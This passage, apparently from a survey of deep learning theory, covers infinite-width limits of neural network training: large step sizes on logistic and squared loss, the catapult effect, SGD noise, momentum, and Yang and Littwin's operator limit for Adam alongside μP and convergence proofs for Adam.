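For two layers, infinite width removes the problem of poor stationary points. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) shows that with the logistic loss the learned classifier solves a convex max-margin problem. To see why this problem is convex, consider a ReLU unit with output weight a and input weights w. Multiplying a by c > 0 and dividing w by c does not change the unit's output, and the smallest value of ½(a² + ‖w‖²) over these rescalings is |a|‖w‖. Minimising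 ½‖θ‖² is therefore the same as minimising the sum of |a|‖w‖ over the units. An infinitely wide network can be described by how much output weight it places on each direction of w, and both the sum and the margins are convex functions of that description.

Penalising a sum of absolute values favours solutions that use few directions, whereas a kernel method penalises a sum of squares and spreads its weight over all of them. The infinitely wide network in this limit is not in the kernel regime, because its scaling allows individual units to move far from their initial values. Infinite-width theory can therefore still describe wide classifiers over unlimited training time, where the NTK fails, although a description this complete exists only for two-layer networks.

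## Finite steps, random batches and momentum

Most of the results so far describe gradient flow, but real training takes finite steps on random batches, usually with momentum. These changes are easy to describe at infinite width because the parameters still move by a combination of training gradients. The step size is harder to describe because the largest usable step depends on the loss, and under squared loss a network trained with steps beyond the linear limit leaves the kernel regime at any width. In this section, n is the width and N is the number of training examples.

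### The second-order term of a step

One step of gradient descent moves the parameters by −ηg, where g = Jᵀ∇C(f). A Taylor expansion of the output at x gives

fₜ₊₁(x) = fₜ(x) − ηKₜ(x, X)∇C(fₜ) + ½η² gᵀHg,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f(x) at some point between the old and the new parameters. The middle term is the kernel equation with a finite step, so only the last term is new. In a ball of fixed radius around θ₀, ‖g‖ is at most A‖∇C‖ and ‖H‖ is at most B/√n, so the last term is at most

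½η²A²B‖∇C‖²/√n.

For both squared loss and cross-entropy, the parameters stay in such a ball over a fixed number of steps, and the total correction vanishes as the width grows.

Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, found that the average correction is smaller still, of order 1/n. They bound the average of a product of m factors, each of which is the network's output or one of its derivatives, by counting powers of the width n. Two factors belong to the same cluster if they share a summed parameter index. With a clusters of even size and b clusters of odd size, the average is at most of order n^(a + b/2 − m/2). The first-order term contains a product of two gradients, which form one cluster of two, so the exponent is 1 − 1 = 0. The second-order term contains products of a second derivative, two gradients and one output. The derivatives form a cluster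 of three and the output a cluster of one, so the exponent is 1 − 2 = −1.

Dyer and Gur-Ari prove the rule for deep linear networks and a few other cases. For general deep networks it is a conjecture that agreed with all their numerical tests. In analyzing the loss, they also assume it is a polynomial in the outputs, which covers squared loss but, strictly speaking, not cross-entropy.

### The largest stable step for squared loss

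With a fixed kernel and squared loss, the error r = f − y follows rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηK)rₜ. Each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. This shrinks the error only if η < 2/λ, so every component converges only if

η < 2/λ_max,

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Above this value the error along the top eigenvector flips its sign at every step and grows exponentially.

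Jacot and colleagues computed the kernel's top eigenvalues on a batch of MNIST data, for which the step-size limit is about 44. A step of 22 would remove the first error pattern in one step but would take 29 steps to halve the second. One large eigenvalue therefore limits the speed of learning along all the other directions.

Lee and colleagues require a slightly smaller step, η < 2/(λ_min + λ_max), for their theorem that a wide network follows its linearised model for all time. Their proof uses the exact update

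rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηJ̃Jₜᵀ)rₜ,

where J̃ is the Jacobian at a point between the old and the new parameters, so the second-order term needs no separate treatment. With the limiting kernel in place of J̃Jₜᵀ, each step would shrink the error by a factor of at least 1 − ηλ_min. The randomness of the initial kernel can cost up to ηλ_min/3 of this shrinkage, and the movement of the parameters can cost as much again. That leaves a factor of 1 − ηλ_min/3. The step lengths then form a geometric series with a finite sum, so the parameters never leave a fixed ball.

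### How cross-entropy changes the limit

The largest stable step size depends on the curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters. As in the proof for penalised training, the part due to the network's own curvature vanishes at large width, leaving JᵀMJ, where M is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. For squared loss, M is the identity and JᵀJ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the kernel, so the limit is again 2/λ_max.

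For the logistic loss, M is diagonal with entries p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If every example has the same p, the largest curvature is p(1 − p)λ_max.

| Probability of the correct class | p(1 − p) | Largest locally stable step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 8/λ_max |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 22/λ_max |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 202/λ_max |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | 2,002/λ_max |

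With k classes and small initial logits, the step-size limit starts at 2k/λ_max. For ten classes, this is ten times the limit for squared loss. As the predictions become confident, the limit grows roughly in inverse proportion to the loss. On separable data, any constant step size is therefore below the limit once the loss is small enough.

This growth happens only if the optimum is at infinity. With smoothed targets of 0.95 and 0.05, training ends at p = 0.95, where the step-size limit is 42/λ_max, and a larger constant step can't settle there.

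### Large constant steps on the logistic loss

With a single training point, no step is too large for the logistic loss, because every update pushes the logit in the correct direction. Instability requires examples that pull in different directions. Suppose two examples, both with label +1, have the features (0.1, 0.995) and (0.1, −0.4975), and training starts at w = 0. The initial stability limit on the step size η is about 13 for the average loss. With η = 20, the loss goes from 0.693 to 0.745, 0.696 and 0.835 over the first three steps, because the second coordinate of w repeatedly overshoots. The first coordinate, which helps both examples, rises from 0 to 1.0, 1.8 and 2.8, and keeps rising until both examples have a comfortable margin and the curvature has fallen.

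Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, proved that this always happens on separable data. They assume features of length at most 1, a margin γ and a start at zero. For every constant step size η:

- the average of the training loss over the first t steps is at most (1 + ln²(γ²ηt) + η²/4)/(γ²ηt), even while the loss oscillates;
- once the loss falls to 1/η or below, it decreases at every later step, at a rate of about 1/(γ²ηt);
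- this happens within about (60/γ²) · max(η, N) steps.

In the two-point example the last bound is 120,000 steps.

The proof extends the comparison inequality that the same group later used to study early stopping. Expanding ‖wₜ₊₁ − u‖² for a comparison vector u produces the term η²‖∇C‖², which is negligible only when the step is small. Features and error signals have size at most 1, so ‖∇C‖² is at most Q, the average size of the error signal. Wu and colleagues add η/(2γ) times the unit separating vector to u. The negative gradient has a component of at least γQ along this vector, so the addition contributes at most −η²Q, which cancels the η²‖∇C‖² term. Under squared loss the error signal has no upper bound, so the cancellation fails.

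Large steps also speed up training. After T steps with η = γ²T/120, the loss is at most of order ln²(T)/T². On some datasets, a constant step size that never increases the loss cannot do better than order 1/T. The faster bound requires at least 120N/γ² steps. For γ = 0.1 and N = 1,000 examples, that is 12 million steps with η = 1,000, and the guaranteed loss is about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

If η stays fixed during training, the theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies from the start of the stable phase, so the classifier converges to the max-margin direction. If η grows in proportion to T, Wu and colleagues do not guarantee this, because their bound on the length of w then grows like η.

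*Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026) has since proved a substantially faster rate in any dimension, and *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) studies how long the unstable phase lasts. For more than two classes, *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* (2026) shows that the number of steps need not depend on the target accuracy. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) shows that fast training does not require instability, obtaining an exponential rate from a simple increasing stepsize schedule that never enters the unstable regime.

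The any-step result requires separable data. According to *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (2026), Meng and colleagues showed that on non-separable data gradient descent may fail to reach the minimum once the step exceeds a critical size. An ℓ2 penalty, like non-separable data, makes the minimiser finite, but *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that on separable data gradient descent still converges, and does so faster, with some steps large enough to cause oscillation.

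#### The width that large steps need

Wu and colleagues also treat the two-layer ReLU network of Ji and Telgarsky, under the same margin assumption on the NTK. Any step size is allowed if the network is wide enough. The hidden weights then stay within a distance R of initialisation, where R is of order η/γ when η is large, and the required width is about

2.6 × 10¹⁰ · η²/γ⁸.

For constant η, the remaining terms give a sufficient width that is polylogarithmic in the number of steps and examples, as in Ji and Telgarsky's theorem. With η proportional to T, which gives the 1/T² rate, the sufficient width grows like T². Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that large steps help a network leave the kernel regime early in training, but it isn't proof, because a smaller width may also be enough.

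### The catapult effect

For squared loss, the linearised model diverges when η exceeds 2/λ_max, yet real networks often train well at such step sizes. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, explained this with a network simple enough to solve. It has one hidden layer without a nonlinearity, f(x) = (1/√n) v·u x, and a single training point x = 1 with target 0. The kernel at this point is λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n, which starts near 2. Gradient descent gives, with no approximation,

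fₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλₜ + η²fₜ²/n) fₜ

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + (ηfₜ²/n)(ηλₜ − 4).

At infinite width the terms with 1/n vanish, λ is constant, and f diverges if η > 2/λ₀. At finite width the outcome depends on the step size:

- If η < 2/λ₀, f shrinks to zero and λ changes only by order 1/n.
- If 2/λ₀ < η < 4/λ₀, |f| grows exponentially until f²/n is of order 1. The second equation then pulls λ down by a finite amount, because ηλ − 4 is negative. Once λ is below 2/η, f shrinks and training converges.
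- If η > 4/λ₀, λ grows together with f, and training diverges.

For example, take n = 1,000,000, λ₀ = 2, f₀ = 1 and η = 1.5. Under the two equations, |f| at first doubles at each step and peaks at about 607 after 10 steps, when the loss is about 370,000 times its initial value. The kernel then falls to about 0.12, far below the limit 2/η = 1.33, so the final minimum is much flatter than the starting point. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect.

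A wider network delays the collapse but does not make it smaller. Since |f| has to grow to order √n and multiplies by ηλ₀ − 1 at each step, the number of steps is about

½ ln n / ln(ηλ₀ − 1).

At n = 10¹² the peak in this example comes after about 20 steps instead of 10. If the number of steps is fixed as the width goes to infinity, the kernel stays constant and the loss grows. If the number of steps grows like ln n, the kernel changes by a finite amount even in the limit. The kernel's eventual divergence under one-hot cross-entropy also depends on the order of limits, but the known bound on its onset is exponential in √n, whereas a catapult takes fewer than 100 steps at any realistic width.

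With several training points, each eigenvector has its own threshold. For models that are quadratic in their parameters, *Quadratic models for understanding catapult dynamics of neural networks* (2022) shows that if η is above 2/λ₁ but below both 2/λ₂ and 4/λ₁, only the error along the top eigenvector grows, and training returns to nearly linear behaviour once λ₁ has fallen. *Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets* (2023) proves that the catapult phase exists for two classes of models. In these models, the squared length of the weights decreases whenever the loss becomes large, but in ReLU networks trained with large enough steps, it can increase considerably.

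The evidence for deep nonlinear networks is experimental. Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same phases in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, but with ReLU the upper limit on the learning rate was about 12/λ₀ instead of 4/λ₀. A wide residual network on CIFAR-10 reached its best test accuracy at a learning rate between the lower and upper limits. All of these experiments used squared loss.

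### Catapults under cross-entropy

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase*, looked for the same phases under the logistic and exponential losses. They found that the phases do not apply to linearly separable data, whose optimum is at infinity. Their proof covers the opposite extreme, two training points with the same input and opposite labels. The output that minimizes the loss is then f = 0, where the average logistic loss is ln 2, or about 0.693.

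A linear model with feature 1 converges to that optimum if η < 8. With larger steps it would diverge under squared loss, but here it does not because the error signal is bounded. At η = 16 it ends up alternating between f = 3.83 and f = −3.83, with a loss of 1.94. A two-layer linear network can escape this cycle. Huang and colleagues prove that for a range of step sizes the loss first grows, then the kernel shrinks and training converges.

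The escape is much slower than under squared loss, although Huang and colleagues don't discuss this. The same model as before, with kernel λ, gives a cycle in which f changes sign at each step. During the cycle each step lowers the kernel by

η f tanh(f/2)/n.

Because the output f stays of order 1, the kernel takes a number of steps proportional to the width n to change by a finite amount, whereas under squared loss it takes about ln n steps. With an initial kernel λ₀ = 2 and learning rate η = 6, f initially alternates between about ±2.58, and the kernel must fall to 1.33 before training can converge. At a width of one million, this decrease takes more than 50,000 steps.

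On data that the NTK separates, the oscillations end instead because the softmax curvature falls as the margins grow, which can happen without any change in the kernel. In the two-layer theorem of Wu and colleagues, the weights travel a distance that does not depend on the width. For a fixed step size and number of steps, the network therefore approaches its linearised model as the width grows, even if the loss oscillates during training. No comparable theorem exists for deep networks trained on cross-entropy with steps this large.

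### Random batches

With a random batch S of b examples, the same Taylor expansion gives, at infinite width,

fₜ₊₁(x) = fₜ(x) − (η/b) Σ K(x, xᵢ) ∇ℓ(fₜ(xᵢ)), with the sum over the examples i in S.

Stochastic gradient descent thus becomes kernel gradient descent on the sampled points. Dyer and Gur-Ari note that their full-batch proof also holds if the sum runs over the batch, and find that the kernel still changes only by order 1/n.

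The limit is random because the choice of batch is random, and increasing the width does not average out this randomness. Suppose two training points have kernel values K(x₁, x₁) = K(x₂, x₂) = 1 and K(x₁, x₂) = 0.5, both have target 1 under squared loss, and the outputs start at zero. With η = 1 and one example per step, the outputs after the first step at every width are (1, 0.5) if the step uses the first example and (0.5, 1) if it uses the second.

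In other scalings the noise disappears. Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2022), in *Law of large numbers and central limit theorem*, study two-layer networks whose output is an average over the units, so that individual units learn features. In their scaling, one unit of training time contains n steps, each of which changes the output by order 1/n. The network therefore averages over n batches per unit of time, so the limit under squared loss is deterministic and the batch size affects only the fluctuations around it. In the kernel regime, a step of ordinary size changes the outputs by order 1, and training may need only a moderate number of steps, so training does not average out the noise in the same way.

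The most recent bounds for deep networks show the same noise as a separate term. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, compare a network after T steps with full-batch kernel gradient descent. Their activations are smooth and bounded, the output weights are fixed, and the loss is squared loss only. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the input dimension, the mean squared gap between the two predictors is at most

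- (ηT)⁴/n for gradient descent,
- (ηT)⁵/n + η for SGD with one example per step.

Increasing the width removes the first term of the SGD bound, but only a smaller step size removes the second. Covering the same training time then takes more steps.

When the true function belongs to the kernel's function space and nothing is assumed about the eigenvalues, gradient descent and SGD both reach an excess error of order 1/√N, which is the best possible rate. For 10,000 examples and ignoring constants, gradient descent needs about 100 steps of constant size and a width of 10¹⁰, while SGD needs about 10,000 steps of size 0.01 and a width of 10¹².

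The known guarantees for SGD on the logistic loss assume a margin γ, as in Ji and Telgarsky's result for two-layer networks. Wu and colleagues analyze logistic regression trained by SGD with a fresh example at each step and an arbitrarily large step size. Averaged over t steps, the error rate on new data is of order 1/(γ²t). This matches the classical guarantee for the perceptron, an algorithm that updates only on examples it misclassifies. The match makes sense because a huge step makes the logits so large that the error signal is close to 0 on a correctly classified example and close to 1 on a misclassified one. Unlike in the full-batch case, large steps improve their bounds by at most logarithmic factors, and whether a greater benefit exists is an open question.

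### Momentum

In terms of the parameters alone, the momentum update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + β(θₜ − θₜ₋₁) − η∇L(θₜ).

The multiplier β is the same for every parameter, so applying the linearised model to both sides gives an equation for the outputs alone:

fₜ₊₁(x) = fₜ(x) + β(fₜ(x) − fₜ₋₁(x)) − ηK(x, X)∇C(fₜ).

Lee and colleagues derive this update for any loss. The kernel is the same as for gradient descent, but the next outputs depend on both the current and previous outputs.

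For squared loss with momentum β, the error e along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ follows eₜ₊₁ = (1 + β − ηλ)eₜ − βeₜ₋₁. It shrinks to zero if and only if ηλ < 2(1 + β), so the largest stable step is 2(1 + β)/λ_max. With β = 0.9 this is 3.8/λ_max, almost twice the limit without momentum. Slow directions benefit more because, when ηλ is very small, updates accumulate over many steps and momentum acts like a learning rate of η/(1 − β), which is ten times η for β = 0.9.

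### Whether the optimisers reach the same solution

Gradient descent, SGD and momentum follow different paths, but for squared loss the linearised model ends in the same place. Every gradient of the linearised model, on any batch, is a combination of the vectors ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀) for the training inputs. Momentum only adds up earlier gradients. The total displacement therefore always has the form

θ − θ₀ = J₀ᵀa

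for some vector a with one entry per training output. If training fits the data, then J₀J₀ᵀa = Ka = y − f(0). When K is invertible this leaves only one possible a, which gives the same kernel regression predictions as gradient flow. The step size, the batches and the momentum have dropped out, as long as training converges. Of all the displacements that fit the data, this one is also the shortest, because any other solution differs from it by a vector orthogonal to every training gradient. Training that stops early has no such guarantee.

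Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, call this property algorithm independence. At infinite width, they replace many small steps of gradient descent with a single "giant leap" by Newton's method. The property does not hold for every algorithm. Adam, for example, rescales each parameter separately, so it leaves the span of the training gradients and can reach a different solution.

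The argument also needs training to end at known outputs, and one-hot cross-entropy has no minimum at finite outputs. The displacement still has the form J₀ᵀa, but no equation Ka = y − f(0) fixes a, and at any finite time a depends on the whole history of training. Suppose two training points have kernel value 1 with themselves and 0 with each other, and the optimiser samples the first point twice as often. Under squared loss, both outputs still converge to their targets. Under the logistic loss, each logit grows like the logarithm of the number of visits, so the difference between the two logits tends to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Their ratio does tend to 1, as the max-margin theorem requires, but the error shrinks only as 1/log t.

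The argument holds again whenever the minimum is reached at finite parameters. With smoothed labels, the loss determines the final logits up to a constant shift for each example, and the restriction to the span of the training gradients then determines the predicted probabilities at every other input. With a penalty ½β‖θ − θ₀‖², where β is now the strength of the penalty, the objective of the linearised model has exactly one minimiser, so every optimiser that converges to a minimum reaches it, including Adam.

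## Infinite-width limits for Adam and other adaptive optimisers

Adam rescales each parameter separately, so the kernel equation for the outputs does not hold. An infinite-width limit still exists, but a nonlinear map replaces the kernel matrix. Yang and Littwin (2023) derived this limit for a large family of optimisers in *Tensor Programs IVb*, along with the corresponding feature-learning limit. Below, n is the width, N is the number of training examples, and χ is the vector of error signals on those examples.

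### Entrywise updates

The theory covers entrywise optimisers. If g₀, …, gₜ are the loss gradients of one weight w at successive steps, the update is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η Qₜ(g₀, …, gₜ)

for some function Qₜ that may differ between layers. For SGD, Qₜ returns the latest gradient. For momentum it returns a weighted sum of all of them. SignSGD, a simplified relative of Adam, uses Q(g) = g/√(g² + ε²), which is close to the sign of g when ε is small. For Adam, Qₜ is the ratio of the two running averages, with ε² under the square root so that the function is smooth. RMSProp, Adagrad and NAdam also belong to the family.

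With infinitely small steps and a Q that uses only the latest gradient, the chain rule gives

f′ = Jθ′ = −η J Q(Jᵀχ),

where Q acts on each entry of the vector Jᵀχ. If Q is the identity, this is the usual kernel equation. If Q is nonlinear, it stands between J and Jᵀ, and the kernel JJᵀ no longer determines how the outputs move.

### Scaling with width

The behaviour of a nonlinear Q depends on the size of its input, and gradients shrink as a network gets wider. In the NTK parametrisation, the gradient of a hidden weight is of order 1/n. If ε stays fixed while n grows, the gradient eventually becomes much smaller than ε. Q is then almost linear, and Adam turns into gradient descent with momentum. Yang and Littwin therefore multiply the gradient by a power of n before applying Q, which keeps the input to Q of order 1. For Adam, this is equivalent to shrinking ε in proportion to the gradients.

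The step size must also be scaled with the width n. An Adam step moves each weight by about η, however small its gradient is. A network has about n² hidden weights, and each affects the output by about 1/n per unit of movement, so a step of constant size would change the output by about ηn.

A parametrisation in this theory thus has four exponents per layer: one each for a fixed multiplier on the weights, their initial size, the step size and the gradient multiplier. These are the two main choices:

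| | Input layer | Hidden layers | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NTK parametrisation** | | | |
| Weight multiplier | 1 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |
| Initial size of weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step size | n^(−1/2) | n⁻¹ | n^(−1/2) |
| Gradient multiplier | n^(1/2) | n | n^(1/2) |
| **μP** | | | |
| Weight multiplier | 1 | 1 | n⁻¹ |
| Initial size of weights | 1 | n^(−1/2) | 1 |
| Step size | 1 | n⁻¹ | 1 |
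| Gradient multiplier | n | n | n |

For SGD, only the product of the last two rows of each block matters. In the NTK parametrisation that product is 1 in every layer, which recovers the usual version.

### The neural tangent operator

In the NTK parametrisation, the limit has a compact form. Pick a weight in layer l at random, and let G_l(x) be the derivative of the network's output at x with respect to that weight, rescaled to order 1. By the chain rule, G_l(x) = d_l(x) z_l(x), where z_l is the activation that the weight multiplies and d_l is the derivative of the output with respect to the input of the unit that the weight feeds. At infinite width, z_l and d_l are independent, and their distributions come from a layer-by-layer Gaussian recursion. The neural tangent operator is

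K_Q(χ)(x) = Σ_l E[ G_l(x) · Q( Σ_b χ_b G_l(x_b) ) ],

where b runs over the training examples. (In the first layer, the average over incoming units becomes a sum over the input coordinates.) The inner sum is the loss gradient of the random weight, Q turns it into an update, and G_l(x) converts the update into a change of the output at x. For an optimiser without memory, the outputs then follow

fₜ₊₁ − fₜ = −η K_Q(χₜ).

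For Q(g) = g, the operator reduces to Σ_b K(x, x_b)χ_b with the ordinary NTK.

Adam's update depends on earlier gradients as well, so its operator takes the whole history of error signals:

fₜ₊₁ − fₜ = −η K_{Qₜ}(χ₀, …, χₜ).

The features G_l do not change during training, so the operator depends on the training history only through the error signals. Suppose there is a single training example, ε is negligible, and the error signal falls from 1 to 0.1 between the first two steps. The second SGD update is then a tenth of the first. With the default β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the second Adam update is 0.74 times the first.

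With Adam, the change in the outputs is still proportional to η. Yang and Littwin point out that no entrywise optimiser in this regime can therefore have a limit such as fₜ₊₁ − fₜ = −ηfₜ − η²fₜ².

Using the operator takes more computation than using the NTK, because the NTK matrix is computed only once, while the operator requires a new expectation at each step, usually with no closed form. Yang and Littwin estimated these expectations by random sampling and compared the result with networks trained by Adam on 100 random examples with squared loss. As width increased from 64 to 512 to 7,000, the networks' outputs came closer to the prediction. They did not run this test with cross-entropy.

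### Why a batch has no ordinary kernel

Suppose a model has two parameters and two training points. The output has gradient (3, 1) at the first point and (−1, 2) at the second, and both error signals are 1. SGD sums the gradients and subtracts η(2, 3) from the parameters, which lowers the output at the first point by (3·2 + 1·3)η = 9η. SignSGD with negligible ε uses the signs of the sum and subtracts η(1, 1), which lowers the same output by 4η.

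If a kernel described SignSGD, the effect of a batch would be the sum of the effects of its examples. Suppose a batch has two examples with loss gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 2), and the first error signal and the learning rate are both 1. The summed gradient is (2, 3), whose signs are (1, 1), so SignSGD lowers output 1 by 4. Signing each gradient separately gives (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which add up to (0, 2) and lower output 1 by only 2. If the first error signal doubles, the summed gradient becomes (5, 4), whose signs are still (1, 1), so the SignSGD update does not change. SGD would lower output 1 by 19 instead of 9.

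In a wide network, doubling one error signal does flip the signs of some of the summed gradients, so the operator responds, but only weakly. If G(x₁) and G(x₂) were independent standard Gaussians, the change in output 1 would be

E[G(x₁) sign(χ₁G(x₁) + χ₂G(x₂))] = √(2/π) · χ₁/√(χ₁² + χ₂²).

It rises from 0.56 to 0.71 when χ₁ goes from 1 to 2 and χ₂ stays at 1. Multiplying both error signals by the same factor has no effect.

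#### The exception for single examples

With one example per step and ε = 0, the sign of a product is the product of the signs, so sign(χ_b G_l(x_b)) = sign(χ_b) sign(d_l(x_b)) sign(z_l(x_b)). The update is then linear in the sign of the error signal, and a fixed matrix does describe it:

fₜ₊₁(x) − fₜ(x) = −η sign(χ_b) K_sign(x, x_b),

K_sign(x, x_b) = Σ_l E[d_l(x) sign(d_l(x_b))] · E[z_l(x) sign(z_l(x_b))].

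Malladi and colleagues derived the same formula independently in order to study the fine-tuning of language models.

The sign kernel is not symmetric, so it is not a kernel in the usual sense. Consider a ReLU network with one hidden layer in which only the output weights train, and let θ be the angle between two inputs. Then

K_sign(x, x_b) = ‖x‖ (1 + cos θ)/(2√(2π)).

If x is twice as long as x_b, a step on x_b changes the output at x twice as much as a step on x changes the output at x_b. For two perpendicular inputs of length 1, the sign kernel is half as large as it is for identical inputs, while the ordinary kernel of the same model is about 0.32 times as large as it is for identical inputs.

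The exception is narrow. Many small SGD steps on single examples add up to nearly the same movement as full-batch gradient flow, but sign updates on single examples do not add up to the full-batch sign update, however small the steps. In the two-parameter example, signing the gradients separately lowers output 1 by 2, while signing their sum lowers it by 4, and reducing η scales both changes equally. The sign kernel also does not describe Adam beyond its first step, even with one example at a time, because Adam's running averages combine gradients from different examples before the division.

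### What the limit theorem assumes

The theorem fixes the number of training steps and then takes the width to infinity. Like the theorem of Jacot and colleagues, it does not apply to a network of fixed width that trains indefinitely.

The activation function must have a continuous derivative that does not vary too sharply, as tanh and GELU do. ReLU does not qualify because its slope jumps at zero, although Yang and Littwin expect their results to hold for it and used it in their numerical test. The update function must be similarly smooth, which for Adam requires ε to be positive. The sign formulas above therefore idealise the case of small ε.

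The error signal may be any reasonably smooth function of the outputs, so the loss doesn't have to be squared loss. Yang and Littwin give cross-entropy as an example. Setting some entries of the error signal to zero at each step gives mini-batches. A more general version of the theorem allows several outputs, which classification needs, and nearly any architecture, including transformers, as long as the network has no trainable parameters that stay single numbers as the width grows.

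Weight decay changes the limit. AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − λ at each step. Yang and Littwin show that the features then shrink on a schedule set by λ, not by the training data, and that the operator changes with them. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari found the same kind of shrinkage for gradient flow.

Limits on the size of an update must also scale with the width n. The Frobenius norm of a layer's update is of order n in a hidden layer and √n in the input and output layers. At large enough width, a clipping threshold that grows more slowly than this norm clips every update, and one that grows faster clips none.

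### Two kinds of limit

The exponents allow many other parametrisations, and Yang and Littwin classify them by how much the hidden activations change during training. If this change is of order n^(−r), then r is 1/2 in the NTK parametrisation and 0 in μP. The classification leaves out parametrisations in which

- training blows up as the width grows;
- the outputs do not move at all;
- the inputs to Q become vanishingly small or infinitely large.

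All the other parametrisations fall into one of two regimes. If r = 0, the network learns features. If r > 0, every layer's features stay fixed and the outputs follow an operator equation. Yang and Littwin call this the operator regime, which for SGD is the kernel regime. The proof assumes a smooth activation similar to ReLU and an optimiser whose first update has the same sign as the gradient. Like the limit theorem, the classification applies to a fixed number of steps.

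In the operator regime, fine-tuning a pretrained network gives the same result as fine-tuning a randomly initialised one, because pretraining does not change the features.

The limit under μP has a simple description for one hidden layer. The output is an average over the units, f(x) = E[v σ(u·x)], and each unit follows the same rule:

v ← v − ηQ(Σ_b χ_b σ(u·x_b)),

u ← u − ηQ(v Σ_b χ_b σ′(u·x_b) x_b).

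The units influence one another only through the error signals. Unlike in the operator regime, the current outputs do not determine the next ones, because two networks with nearly the same outputs can have quite different hidden units. According to *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025), the μP limit follows finite networks closely over long periods of training, while finite networks in the NTK parametrisation behave differently from their limit.

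### Standard parametrisation with SGD and with Adam

Yang and Littwin remark that the standard parametrisation, in which hidden and output weights start at size 1/√n, is in the kernel regime when SGD uses its largest stable step size, but in the feature-learning regime when Adam does. They suggest this may have contributed to Adam's success.

In a network with at least two hidden layers, the output's gradient is of order 1/√n for each of the n² weights in a hidden layer and of order 1 for each of the n output weights. Its squared norm is therefore of order n, and an SGD step changes the output by about ηn, so η can be at most of order 1/n. Each hidden weight then moves by about n^(−3/2). A unit has n incoming weights, so its input changes by only about 1/√n.

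An Adam step changes every weight by about η. The effects of these changes on a unit with n incoming weights mostly add up, so the unit's input changes by about ηn. If η is of order 1/n, this change is of order 1 and does not vanish as the width grows.

The remark about Adam needs a qualification, because this step violates the stability condition in Yang and Littwin's own theorem. When every unit in the last hidden layer changes by order 1 with the same sign as its output weight, the output changes by about n · (1/√n) = √n. Keeping this change bounded requires a step of order n^(−3/2), at which the features again stay fixed in the infinite-width limit.

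| Optimiser and parametrisation | Step size for hidden weights | Change in a hidden unit | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, standard | n⁻¹ | n^(−1/2) | 1 |
| Adam, standard | n⁻¹ | 1 | n^(1/2) |
| Adam, standard | n^(−3/2) | n^(−1/2) | 1 |
| Adam, μP | n⁻¹ | 1 | 1 |

The claim about Adam is true if "stable" refers only to the hidden features, but not if it includes the output. μP removes the conflict by giving the output weights an effective size of 1/n instead of 1/√n, which makes them 64 times smaller at a width of 4,096. In practice, a large jump in the logits may not make training fail under cross-entropy, because the error signal stays bounded and an Adam update has about the same size regardless of the error's size.

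### Convergence proofs for Adam

The limit theorem describes Adam's path over a fixed number of steps but doesn't show that training succeeds. Gao (2026), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Adam for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, proved that Adam drives the squared loss to zero in wide two-layer tanh networks. The result applies to networks with the NTK scaling 1/√n in which all weights train, and it holds for all time.

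Gao writes the stabilising constant and the step size as ε = ε̄/√n and η = η̄ε. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel on the training inputs, divided by N because the loss is an average. With full batches, the conditions for a failure probability δ are, up to constants,

- ε̄ at least √(log(2/δ));
- η̄ at most 1 − β₁;
- width n at least log(N/δ)/λ₀ + log(2/δ)/λ₀².

Each step then multiplies the loss by at most 1 − cη̄λ₀, for some constant c. This holds for any fixed β₁ and β₂ below 1.

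The proof adapts the all-time argument for gradient descent:

1. Within a distance of order √(nλ₀) of the initial parameters, the smallest eigenvalue of the empirical kernel stays above λ₀/4.
2. Gradient entries are of order 1/√n, so the condition on ε̄ makes ε at least as large as every √v̂ₜ. The factor ε/(√v̂ₜ + ε) that multiplies each step is then between ½ and 1 for every weight.
3. The momentum average m̂ₜ lags behind the current gradient. Gao adds a multiple of the squared lag to the loss, and this sum shrinks by a constant factor at each step.
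4. The total distance travelled is therefore at most of order √(C₀/λ₀), where C₀ is the initial loss, and the parameters never leave the region in step 1.

Because of the second step, the theorem covers only a version of Adam that is close to gradient descent with momentum. The damping is so strong that Adam changes the relative step sizes of different weights by at most a factor of 2. With ε̄ = 1 and a width of 10,000, ε is 0.01, a million times the usual default of 10⁻⁸. Yang and Littwin's theorem holds for any positive ε, measured relative to the size of the gradients, so it includes the strongly nonlinear case, but only for a fixed number of steps.

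#### Random batches

With mini-batches, the same random examples determine both the numerator and the denominator of Adam's update. The update is then biased even though the gradient itself is not. Gao controls the bias by averaging the squared gradients over a long time, which means taking β₂ close to 1. For batches of b examples, let

ρ_b = 1 + (N − b)/(b(N − 1)λ₀).

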